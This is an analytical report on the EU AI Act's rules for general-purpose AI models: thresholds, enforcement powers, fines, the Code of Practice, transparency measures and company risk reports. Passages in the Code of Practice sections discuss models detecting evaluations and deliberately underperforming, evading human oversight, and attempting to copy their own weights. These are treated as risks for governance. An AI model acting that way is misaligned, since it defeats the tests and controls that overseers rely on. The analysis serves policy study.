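Hacker and colleagues also note that rapid progress in training methods had weakened the threshold before it was properly in use. The Future Society put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year. After one year, a model as capable as GPT-4 would take 10^25 FLOP to train, which is exactly at the threshold. After three years it would take 2.5 × 10^24, and its provider would have only the basic duties.

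A model can use less compute by using only some of its parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only those parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that used 40 billion at a time and was trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the 70-billion-parameter model in the table.

High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, so a model can stop meeting the definition because others have overtaken it. That makes sense if the upper tier is mainly meant to address what new and poorly understood abilities might do. It makes much less sense if the tier is meant to address known dangers. A model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers can still do so after a better model comes out.

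As developers spend more on training, the 10^25 FLOP threshold also covers models that are no longer close to the most advanced. Hacker and colleagues write that many of the language models on the market would count as systemically risky. Raising the threshold would exclude these models but miss more of the efficient ones, while lowering it would do the opposite.

Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It would make these changes through a delegated act, a rule that it adopts itself and that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. According to Hacker and colleagues, the threshold is already being reviewed for possible revision, but the version of the Act in force on 27 July 2026 still set it at 10^25 FLOP.

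Compute is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, but it is much less suitable as the only test. How well the rule works therefore depends largely on whether the Commission is willing to designate models below the threshold and to accept good arguments from providers of models above it.

### What the Commission can demand

Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission three main powers over providers, which it exercises through the AI Office.

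Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider for documents and information. It can evaluate the model if these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if it needs to investigate the risks of a systemic-risk model, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. Under *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code, through programming interfaces or other technical means. Before an evaluation, the Commission must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

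The third power is to require changes. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* lists three kinds. The Commission can tell a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The article calls these "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined. The AI Office may first hold talks with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that promise binding.

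The first item on the list leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can order a provider to write missing technical documentation, but it has no equally direct way to order missing tests for dangerous abilities. It would have to evaluate the model itself and find a serious concern before it could require mitigation. The Commission can therefore order paperwork more easily than safety work, even though the tier's purpose is to reduce risk.

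The gap is smaller than it looks because the Commission can still fine a provider for breaking Article 55. It can also restrict or withdraw a model whenever this is "necessary and appropriate", a condition that doesn't mention a prior evaluation. But withdrawing a model over one missing test would be drastic, and the provider would probably argue in court that it was disproportionate.

### How large a fine can be

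The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover of €500 million or less.

| Annual turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €300,000 | €15 million | 150% |
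| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €100 billion | €3 billion | €3 billion | 3% |

A company with €10 million in turnover could in theory owe a fine of one and a half times its annual sales. For Aleph Alpha, whose 2023 revenue was reportedly below €1 million, the maximum fine would have been more than fifteen times its annual sales.

For breaches of the rules on AI systems, the Act caps a small or medium-sized company's fine at the lower of the two amounts. Article 101 has no such provision for models. If it did, the company in the first row would face a fine of at most €300,000. The omission is surprising, given how much the Act's drafters worried about European start-ups.

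The Commission is unlikely to fine a small company anything close to the maximum. It must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. In setting the fine, it must consider proportionality, the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice. The provider can respond to the preliminary findings before the Commission decides, and the Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

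For a large company, the maximum fine is far higher than the direct cost of compliance. The Future Society estimated that the Parliament's stricter text would have added about €1 million to the cost of GPT-4, while a company with €100 billion in turnover could be fined up to €3 billion. But compliance could also delay a release. Such a company takes in more than €8 billion a month, and if its rivals are about to release a better model, losing even part of that may look worse than a fine that might never come.

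### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It did not change Articles 51 to 55, the powers in Articles 91 to 93 or the fines in Article 101. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the regulation neither suspended nor deferred the obligations for general-purpose models, but it does affect their providers in several ways.

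The legal status of the Code of Practice has changed. The Commission could previously approve a code through an implementing act. Now it only assesses whether a code adequately covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes the result. According to a recital, codes have "limited legal effect" and, unlike harmonised standards, give no presumption of conformity.

The biggest addition is a set of powers over AI systems. The AI Office is now the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as its developer. This would normally include a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Exceptions include systems used by courts and the police. The Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

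For these systems, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until the company cooperates, or about €13.7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion. Articles 91 to 93 contain no comparable powers over models. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for calculating the amount, but the paragraph that grants the power refers only to fines.

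The Office therefore has stronger powers to investigate ChatGPT than to investigate the GPT model inside it. This may matter less in practice, because the amendments allow the Office to use the information it collects for the purposes of the whole AI Act. On a plain reading, documents from an inspection of the chatbot could also be evidence about the model. But the Office would need a genuine reason to inspect the chatbot, and a provider would surely object if the inspection looked like a pretext.

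The amendments also strengthen the position of some downstream providers. The supplier of an AI model that goes into a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. National authorities will be able to impose fines for breaches. This partly answers the complaint that small businesses have little bargaining power against the companies whose models they use, though they must still negotiate the details.

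The amendments also make two smaller changes. Model providers may now process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases, subject to safeguards. The AI Office is to have "adequate resources" for enforcement, but the amendments leave the amount to the EU's budget negotiations.

The change that drew most attention delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. For now, the EU's rules are nearly the opposite of what France, Germany and Italy wanted in 2023. The developer of a large model already has enforceable safety duties, while a company that uses the model to sort job applications has another year before the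 high-risk requirements apply.

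## Does the Code of Practice make the obligations firmer or softer?

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Most of the detail on how to do so is in the Code of Practice, which no company has to sign.

For companies that sign, the Code makes the duties firmer in most respects. It adds documents, deadlines and test conditions to obligations that Article 55 states in only a few lines, and an official can easily check whether a document arrived on time. But providers still decide the most important question, how much risk is acceptable.

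### What a signature is worth

Under Article 55(2), following the Code helps a provider to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity. Suppose the Commission suspects that a provider has tested its model badly. If the provider followed a harmonised standard on testing, the Commission must treat the provider as compliant unless the Commission can show otherwise. If the provider followed the Code, it has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can reach its own view. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states in its safety and security chapter that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

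The Code also creates no legally binding obligations of its own, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. A signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines has not broken the law by that alone, but it has weakened its main evidence that it complies with Article 55, and the Commission can fine it for breaching that article. Researchers sometimes describe the Code as if it were law. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, write that it "mandates" continuous risk management, which is true at most for the companies that signed.

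The Commission could once have brought the Code closer to law. The original Article 56, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, let the Commission give a code "general validity within the Union". The Act did not explain the phrase, but it arguably meant that companies that hadn't signed the code would also have to follow it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed this power. *Article 56* also lets the Commission write common rules if there is no adequate code, but the Commission and the AI Board have already accepted this one as adequate.

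Signatories mostly gain an easier relationship with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The Commission has also said that it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code, and that other companies may receive more requests for information.

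### Who wrote it

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, nine months after the Act entered into force. The AI Office appointed 13 unpaid independent experts to lead four working groups and write the text. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk. In 2023 he had thought a voluntary code too uncertain to replace a legal testing requirement. The Code he was helping to write was also voluntary, but it explained how to meet such a requirement.

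Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024, and the chairs published drafts in November, December and March. The chairs did not need a consensus, so they could adopt a rule that most participants disliked. But model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while everyone else relied mainly on written comments and a few large meetings where only some could speak. This arrangement makes sense because developers know the technology best and only they can sign. It also gave them influence, because a code that no large developer signed would have had little effect.

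The American government added to the pressure. Fortune reports that in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned European countries against "tightening the screws" on US technology companies. The Code's final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

### The risks that became optional

The first draft treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk that providers had to assess. The December draft replaced disinformation with large-scale manipulation, such as interference in elections. Both drafts also covered large-scale discrimination. But the March draft listed risks to democratic processes and fundamental rights only "for potential consideration", and its summary of changes described them as additional risks providers "may choose" to assess.

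On 25 March, current and former lawmakers who had worked on the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. In the letter, which Fortune published in full, they called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow an agreed law through a code of practice, and warned that providers with extreme political positions could distort European elections. Brando Benifei, the first signatory, believed American pressure was behind the change and thought it naive to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration.

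Their legal argument was strong. The Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and a voluntary document cannot remove a risk from that definition. The Code might still have done so in practice, because a regulator that had accepted it would have found it awkward to punish a company for following it.

The law-makers got part of what they wanted. Under the final text by Samwald and colleagues, every signatory must assess four specified risks:

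- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Large-scale election interference would probably fall under manipulation. Discrimination is not among the four risks. Signatories must consider it when they look for other risks, but they decide whether it is systemic, which requires it to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A provider could well conclude that discrimination fails this test, because much weaker models discriminate too, and may then not have to do anything about it. Leading MEPs nevertheless described the final Code as a compromise that kept the core protections.

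### Following the Code step by step

Suppose the company whose model might help someone break into a hospital's computers has signed the Code. The table shows who sets the standard at each step and who checks the company's work.

| Step | Who sets the standard | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Write a framework | The provider, which must match the state of the art | The AI Office, which receives a full copy |
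| Identify risks | The Code for four risks, the provider for the rest | The AI Office, through a later report |
| Set risk tiers | The provider | The AI Office, which can read the provider's justification |
| Evaluate the model | The Code in general terms, the provider for particular tests | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions |
| Decide whether to proceed | The provider | The AI Office, usually after the decision |
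| Report on the model | The Code | The AI Office |
| Assign responsibility | The Code, with room for variation | The company's board and auditors, then the AI Office |
| Report incidents | The Code | The AI Office, if the provider notices the incident |

The company first writes a framework describing how it will manage risk. It must have this ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission about its model and at least two weeks before release. The framework includes an estimate of when the company will build a more dangerous model than any it has now. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days but does not have to approve it. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template with sample wording and blanks for a company to fill in.

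Next the company works out how things could go wrong, for example by describing how criminals might use the model to enter the hospital's network. It then defines tiers of danger, which must be measurable, depend on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. In an invented example, the lowest tier might cover models that help a beginner find known weaknesses, a higher tier models that can enter a badly defended network by themselves, and a still higher tier models that can enter a well-defended one. The company also decides which safeguards each tier needs, and adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something.

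The testing rules are more exact. Testers must try to draw out as much of the model's capability as a real attacker could, and they must have access, where appropriate, to a version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but a word such as "moderate" is enough.

The company must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that already counts as safe, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The chapter gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search, which makes the exception fairly easy to use, though the company must then allow for the extra uncertainty. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts and found that between 62 and 87 percent,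 depending on the type of risk, agreed that outside audits before release would effectively reduce risk, and 98 percent thought such audits technically feasible.

A company that signs the Code promises that if it finds a model's risk unacceptable, it will not proceed until it has made the risk acceptable, withholding or withdrawing the model if necessary. This adds to Article 55, which contains no such explicit rule, but the company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable.

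A company has less freedom over security. At a minimum, it must aim to keep out a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It must also defend against insider threats, including attempts by the model to copy its own weights. The chapter lists particular measures, such as encryption and background checks on staff, and a company that omits one needs an alternative that achieves the same purpose. These rules do not apply if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download.

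The company must give the AI Office a report justifying its decision to release the model by the day of release. The report must include the conditions under which the company's reasons would no longer hold and all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation. Random samples make it harder for the company to show only flattering examples. The company can submit the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and receives a shorter version first. It can release the model without waiting for a reply. It normally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. The public gets a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

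Within the company, different people must oversee, manage, monitor and audit the risk. Under the arrangement that the chapter treats as sufficient, the executive who monitors risk cannot also run research or product development, because someone in both roles would have a reason to play down a danger that might delay a release. The rules still left enough doubt that the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the Code, offers a detailed checklist.

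Finally, the company must report serious incidents, even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
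| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Code is clearly firmer than the Act on when providers must report, since the Act requires only a report "without undue delay". The Code may also cover more incidents. If an attacker entered a hospital's network and left without taking or changing anything, the break-in would probably not be a serious incident under the Act, but it could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. A provider that did not want to report it could argue that the Code gives priority to the Act's definitions. The AI Office could settle the question with a sentence of guidance.

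### Who signed and who refused

Kroet reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. The European Commission now lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the other listed companies are smaller and probably have no systemic-risk model, so the safety chapter makes little difference to them for now. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

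Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers testing and risk, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. In a post on X in July 2025, xAI said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Code were harmful to innovation and the copyright rules were an overreach. The parts it rejected are the closest to the disclosure that the three governments had preferred in 2023.

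Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He had a point about the level of detail, since the Act does not mention random samples of test results or describe the attackers a company must keep out. But someone has to specify how companies meet a duty to reduce risk, and Meta is free to propose its own details.

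Meta has a safety policy all the same. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists published frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Meta's version is dated four days after the Code. Meta still has all the duties in Article 55, but it has not promised to send the AI Office every update, or to release a model only if it judges the risk acceptable under the Code's procedure.

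### Should companies set their own limits?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that providers' wide discretion and industry's role in writing codes and standards could together weaken the constraints on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision.

Suppose two companies each have a model that can break into a poorly defended network by itself. The first company treats this capability as dangerous and gives access only to customers whose identity it has checked. The second treats a model as dangerous only if it can break into well-defended networks, so it releases its model to everyone and adds an ordinary filter. Both companies can define a measurable risk tier and write a justification for it. The AI Office can object to the second company's limit, but it has no official threshold to cite, and the company knows more about its model than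 the Office does.

The case for letting companies set the tiers is that nobody knows enough to prescribe good ones. Samwald and colleagues call the search for effective methods "an evolving challenge". A threshold based on a particular test could become useless once developers trained their models on it, and a bad threshold might be worse than none if companies stopped looking for dangers below it. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They also recommend reviewing the chapter regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases.

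This is a good reason not to write a detailed scale of danger into the Code, but a weaker reason to have no minimum. The security rules already describe the least capable outside attackers that a company must plan for, and let companies aim higher. The Code could set a similar minimum for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons without prescribing a test.

The requirement to match the state of the art may make the obligations somewhat firmer. The chapter defines the term as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what most providers accept as best practice. If one company adopts a stricter tier for sound reasons, its rivals will find a looser tier harder to defend. But a company can also loosen its tiers, as long as it records and explains the change and can still claim to match the state of the art. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which shows that companies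 do revise policies that put them at a competitive disadvantage. A signatory at least has to explain such a change to a regulator.

How well this works depends on how closely the AI Office can read each framework. The chairs drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or find another way to limit the group, and to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. The unit had 36 people when enforcement began. A unit that size can argue with a dozen companies about where their tiers belong, but it would have much less time for each of several dozen.

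### What the tests can show

Tiers also depend on tests that can identify which tier a model has reached. Prandi and colleagues compared 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as possible sources of risk. They used a language model to sort the questions, after checking its judgement against human experts on a sample of 597.

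On average, 61.6 percent of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2 percent concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously. A company could therefore publish excellent scores on all six benchmarks without learning anything about some of the dangers that worry people most.

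The finding is narrow because nearly nine-tenths of the questions came from two benchmarks, one on general knowledge and one on social bias. The researchers left out coding tests, and multiple-choice questions cannot test whether a model can break into a network. The Code also requires open-ended testing, so a signatory could not rely on these benchmarks alone.

The gap matters more for the exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A provider that uses this exemption needs no outside evaluators. To qualify, it must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant, simple benchmarks, apart from minor differences. It must also rule out any other differences it knows of that would raise the risk. The earlier model can be one released before the Code was published, even if it never went through the Code's risk assessment,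 as long as the provider knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. If the benchmarks miss an ability such as evading oversight, and the provider doesn't otherwise know about it, the new model could be more dangerous and still qualify.

Better tests face a different problem, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test. Some recent models' outputs during tests have included suspicions that they were being evaluated. Samwald and colleagues list the ability to recognise an evaluation as a possible source of systemic risk, and their definition of deception includes detecting a test and underperforming on it.

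A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily change its behaviour, and its suspicion matters more for some tests than for others. If a model breaks into a practice network, it has shown that it can, whatever it suspected. A failed attempt is less informative, because the model might have held back. Tests of whether a model would misuse its access are the least reliable, because behaving well when it suspects it is being watched is weak evidence that it would behave well otherwise.

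Signatories must use methods that reduce the risk of a model deliberately underperforming on tests, and must show that test results also apply outside the test setting. That is hard to show for a model that can recognise a test. Under the Code, a provider in that position should widen its safety margin, but the provider decides how wide the margin should be.

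## What has disclosure revealed and changed at AI companies?

Researchers have often measured how much AI companies disclose, but much less often whether disclosure changes what the companies do. A company can openly describe a model's dangers and still release it unchanged, or fix a flaw without ever disclosing it. High transparency scores are therefore weak evidence of safety, although outsiders can learn a good deal from what companies publish.

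### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest-running measurement of disclosure is an annual ranking by researchers at Stanford and other American universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four cover what went into a company's flagship model, such as data and compute; 30 cover the model itself, its tests and its release; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 decisions. They settled the rest by discussion, then gave each company a week to respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

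The Index awards companies points for disclosing specific information, not for their conduct. For example, a company earns a point on one indicator by publishing the level of risk at which it would hold back a model, whether that threshold is strict or lax.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The last figure isn't directly comparable with the other two, although Wan and colleagues describe it as a reversal of earlier progress. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and revised the other 36, making several stricter. For example, a vague description of a model's abilities used to earn a point, but a company must now list the abilities it deliberately trained for.

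The researchers also scored different companies each year, so the last two rows of this table follow the same groups of companies over time, using the individual scores that Wan and colleagues report.

| Companies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both 2024 and 2025 | – | about 55 | 49 |
| The six scored in all three years | 36 | about 53 | 43 |

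The nine companies in both recent editions lost about six points on average, compared with a 17-point drop in the overall average. Four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5 and pulled the overall average down by another eight or nine points. Mistral, which dropped from 55 to 18, accounts for most of the decline among the nine. The researchers had scored one of its open models in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, and they compiled its 2025 report themselves because the company didn't submit one. The other eight went from an average of about 55 to 53, on a harder test.

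Changes in individual answers are better evidence that some companies have become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. Meta still disclosed the type of chip it had used but no longer disclosed the number. Even AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that came third in 2025, stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

The Index has led companies to disclose more, at least for a while. In 2023 the researchers relied on what was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, and those that did released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. One company that declined told the researchers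 that its team was too busy.

### Who discloses, and about what

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 in 2025, more than twice the average of companies that also serve consumers. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and advertises its models to businesses as "enterprise-grade". These scores fit the argument that transparency works best when the recipient bears the risk, because a business can be liable for the mistakes of a model it builds on.

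The largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. They also found that developers disclosed the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most. This is a problem for a law whose strictest rules apply to models based on the compute they used.

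Companies disclosed more about what their models can do than about the risks they pose. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released the model. Three published evidence on whether their safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a good score reflects ability or memorized answers.

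Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice, including xAI, which signed only part of it, scored 11.2 points higher than the others. Without IBM, the gap shrinks to about four points. The Code appeared in July 2025, after companies had prepared their reports, and Wan and colleagues do not think it had affected the scores. They do see its influence on one policy, Google's safety framework. Google added harmful manipulation to the framework, a risk that the Code requires signatories to assess. The paper discloses that Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, also helped write the Code.

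The latest edition Stanford CRFM lists is from December 2025, so the Index doesn't yet cover the period after fines became possible in August 2026. Wan and colleagues expected scores to rise in the next edition because of the duty to publish a training summary.

### The training summaries

That duty provides the most direct test so far of an EU transparency rule. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Dick Blankvoort and Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation describe their method for grading the summaries on transparency and usefulness. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete and detailed enough. The usefulness grade reflects whether people can use the summary to exercise their rights, for example over copyright or personal data.

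After an exhaustive search, the team had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, five months after the duty began to apply. On 7 August, five days after fines became possible, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries, 38 of them graded. The 20 missing summaries were for models that the researchers thought already needed one. That count excluded older models with a deadline in 2027. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries found and 46 missing.

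The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the prospect of a fine mattered more than the duty alone. Companies also released many new models in those months, and the researchers may have become better at finding documents. Coverage has not improved since August, when the summaries found made up about two-thirds of the combined total of found and missing ones. The share was slightly lower in the later tally. The comparison is rough because one summary can cover several models.

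The Lab has graded 64 of the 80:

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

Most of the best grades went to smaller or publicly minded developers, such as the French company Pleias, which received an A+ for both transparency and usefulness for one of its summaries. All 14 graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic received a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The companies whose models fall under the EU's strictest rules have thus mostly published summaries that are of little use to rights holders.

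The training-data summary for Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compares the answers in the summaries published before the fines began. The Apertus developers reported that they had used no customer data, bought no licensed data and done no web crawling of their own. A novelist who suspects that the model learned from her books can therefore rule out those three sources and concentrate on the public datasets. The developers had an easier task than most, because they had few kinds of data to explain and no licensing deals to protect.

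Microsoft's Phi-4 is at the low end, with a D for transparency and the only F for usefulness. Maynard found that Microsoft had published its disclosure for the Phi-4 family in its own format, a "data summary card". In August the Lab criticised Microsoft's habit of writing that it "may use" a given method to filter illegal content. Readers cannot tell from this wording whether Microsoft applied the method to the model in question. Several of the company's later summaries received a C+ for transparency.

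Some faults were common to most providers:

- They reported using Common Crawl, a huge and regularly updated copy of the web, without identifying which version, so nobody can look up which pages it contained.
- None listed the websites it had crawled, although the official template asks for them.
- Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, which a website owner needs to know in order to block them.

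Maynard is right that some of the template's questions reveal little. The largest size band for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", includes both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a Hugging Face model with only 3 billion parameters. He also points out that nobody audits the answers. But he undersells the template when he describes it as little more than a set of tick boxes, because the Lab's complaints are about companies leaving out details requested in it.

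The documents were hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. In *Recommendations*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) ask the AI Office to consider a central portal with an online form, which would be cheap and would make it obvious who had not filed. In August the Lab noticed that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol's is still listed as missing. Among Chinese developers, only MiniMax had a summary in August, but ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek have since published theirs.

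The grades measure the quality of disclosure, and nobody has shown that a summary led a company to change what data it collects. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to say as little as possible about training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The Lab found that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits, so rights holders evidently found grounds to sue without them.

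### Voluntary promises

Sixteen companies signed the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration began to collect in 2023. In a 2025 study that Wan and colleagues cite, Wang and colleagues scored the public evidence that the companies had kept these commitments. The commitment to protect model weights from theft had the least evidence. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing about it.

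Those 11 companies may still have protected their models well. The score depends on what a company publishes, so a company that has excellent security but publishes nothing about it scores the same as one with no security. This is a serious weakness in a voluntary promise with no duty to report, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept it.

Fear of helping thieves doesn't fully explain why companies withhold information. For the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their measures against theft, some for the first time. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, even though Google had cited security as a reason for withholding other details. Wan and colleagues think companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security.

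Many large developers have also published safety frameworks, and seven of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed risk thresholds. Outsiders can hold a company to a published threshold, but only until the company rewrites it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. Anyone could see the change because the policy was public, but the prospect of criticism didn't prevent it.

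That same month, Anthropic published its first Risk Report, which assesses the dangers from its own models. The company was thus telling the public more about its risks while promising less about what it would do unilaterally. A law that required only disclosure would allow this.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's Risk Reports have revealed things that no law would have brought to light so soon. The second, published in August 2026, runs to 186 pages. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the exercise, credits the company with disclosing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also admitted that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous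 use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reading of the document, links the gap to a higher risk rating for known chemical and biological threats.

Outside review has made these reports more informative. METR (2026) examined a section of the February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It thought the evidence in the report was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, with too small a sample and too few answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended better surveys and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

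The August report led to a more important disagreement. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

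A difference of 0.03 matters mainly because Anthropic's own policy sets a threshold at two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

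The central estimate was below two, so the public sentence was not false. But Anthropic had left out its doubt about the estimate, and only someone with access to the private report could have known that.

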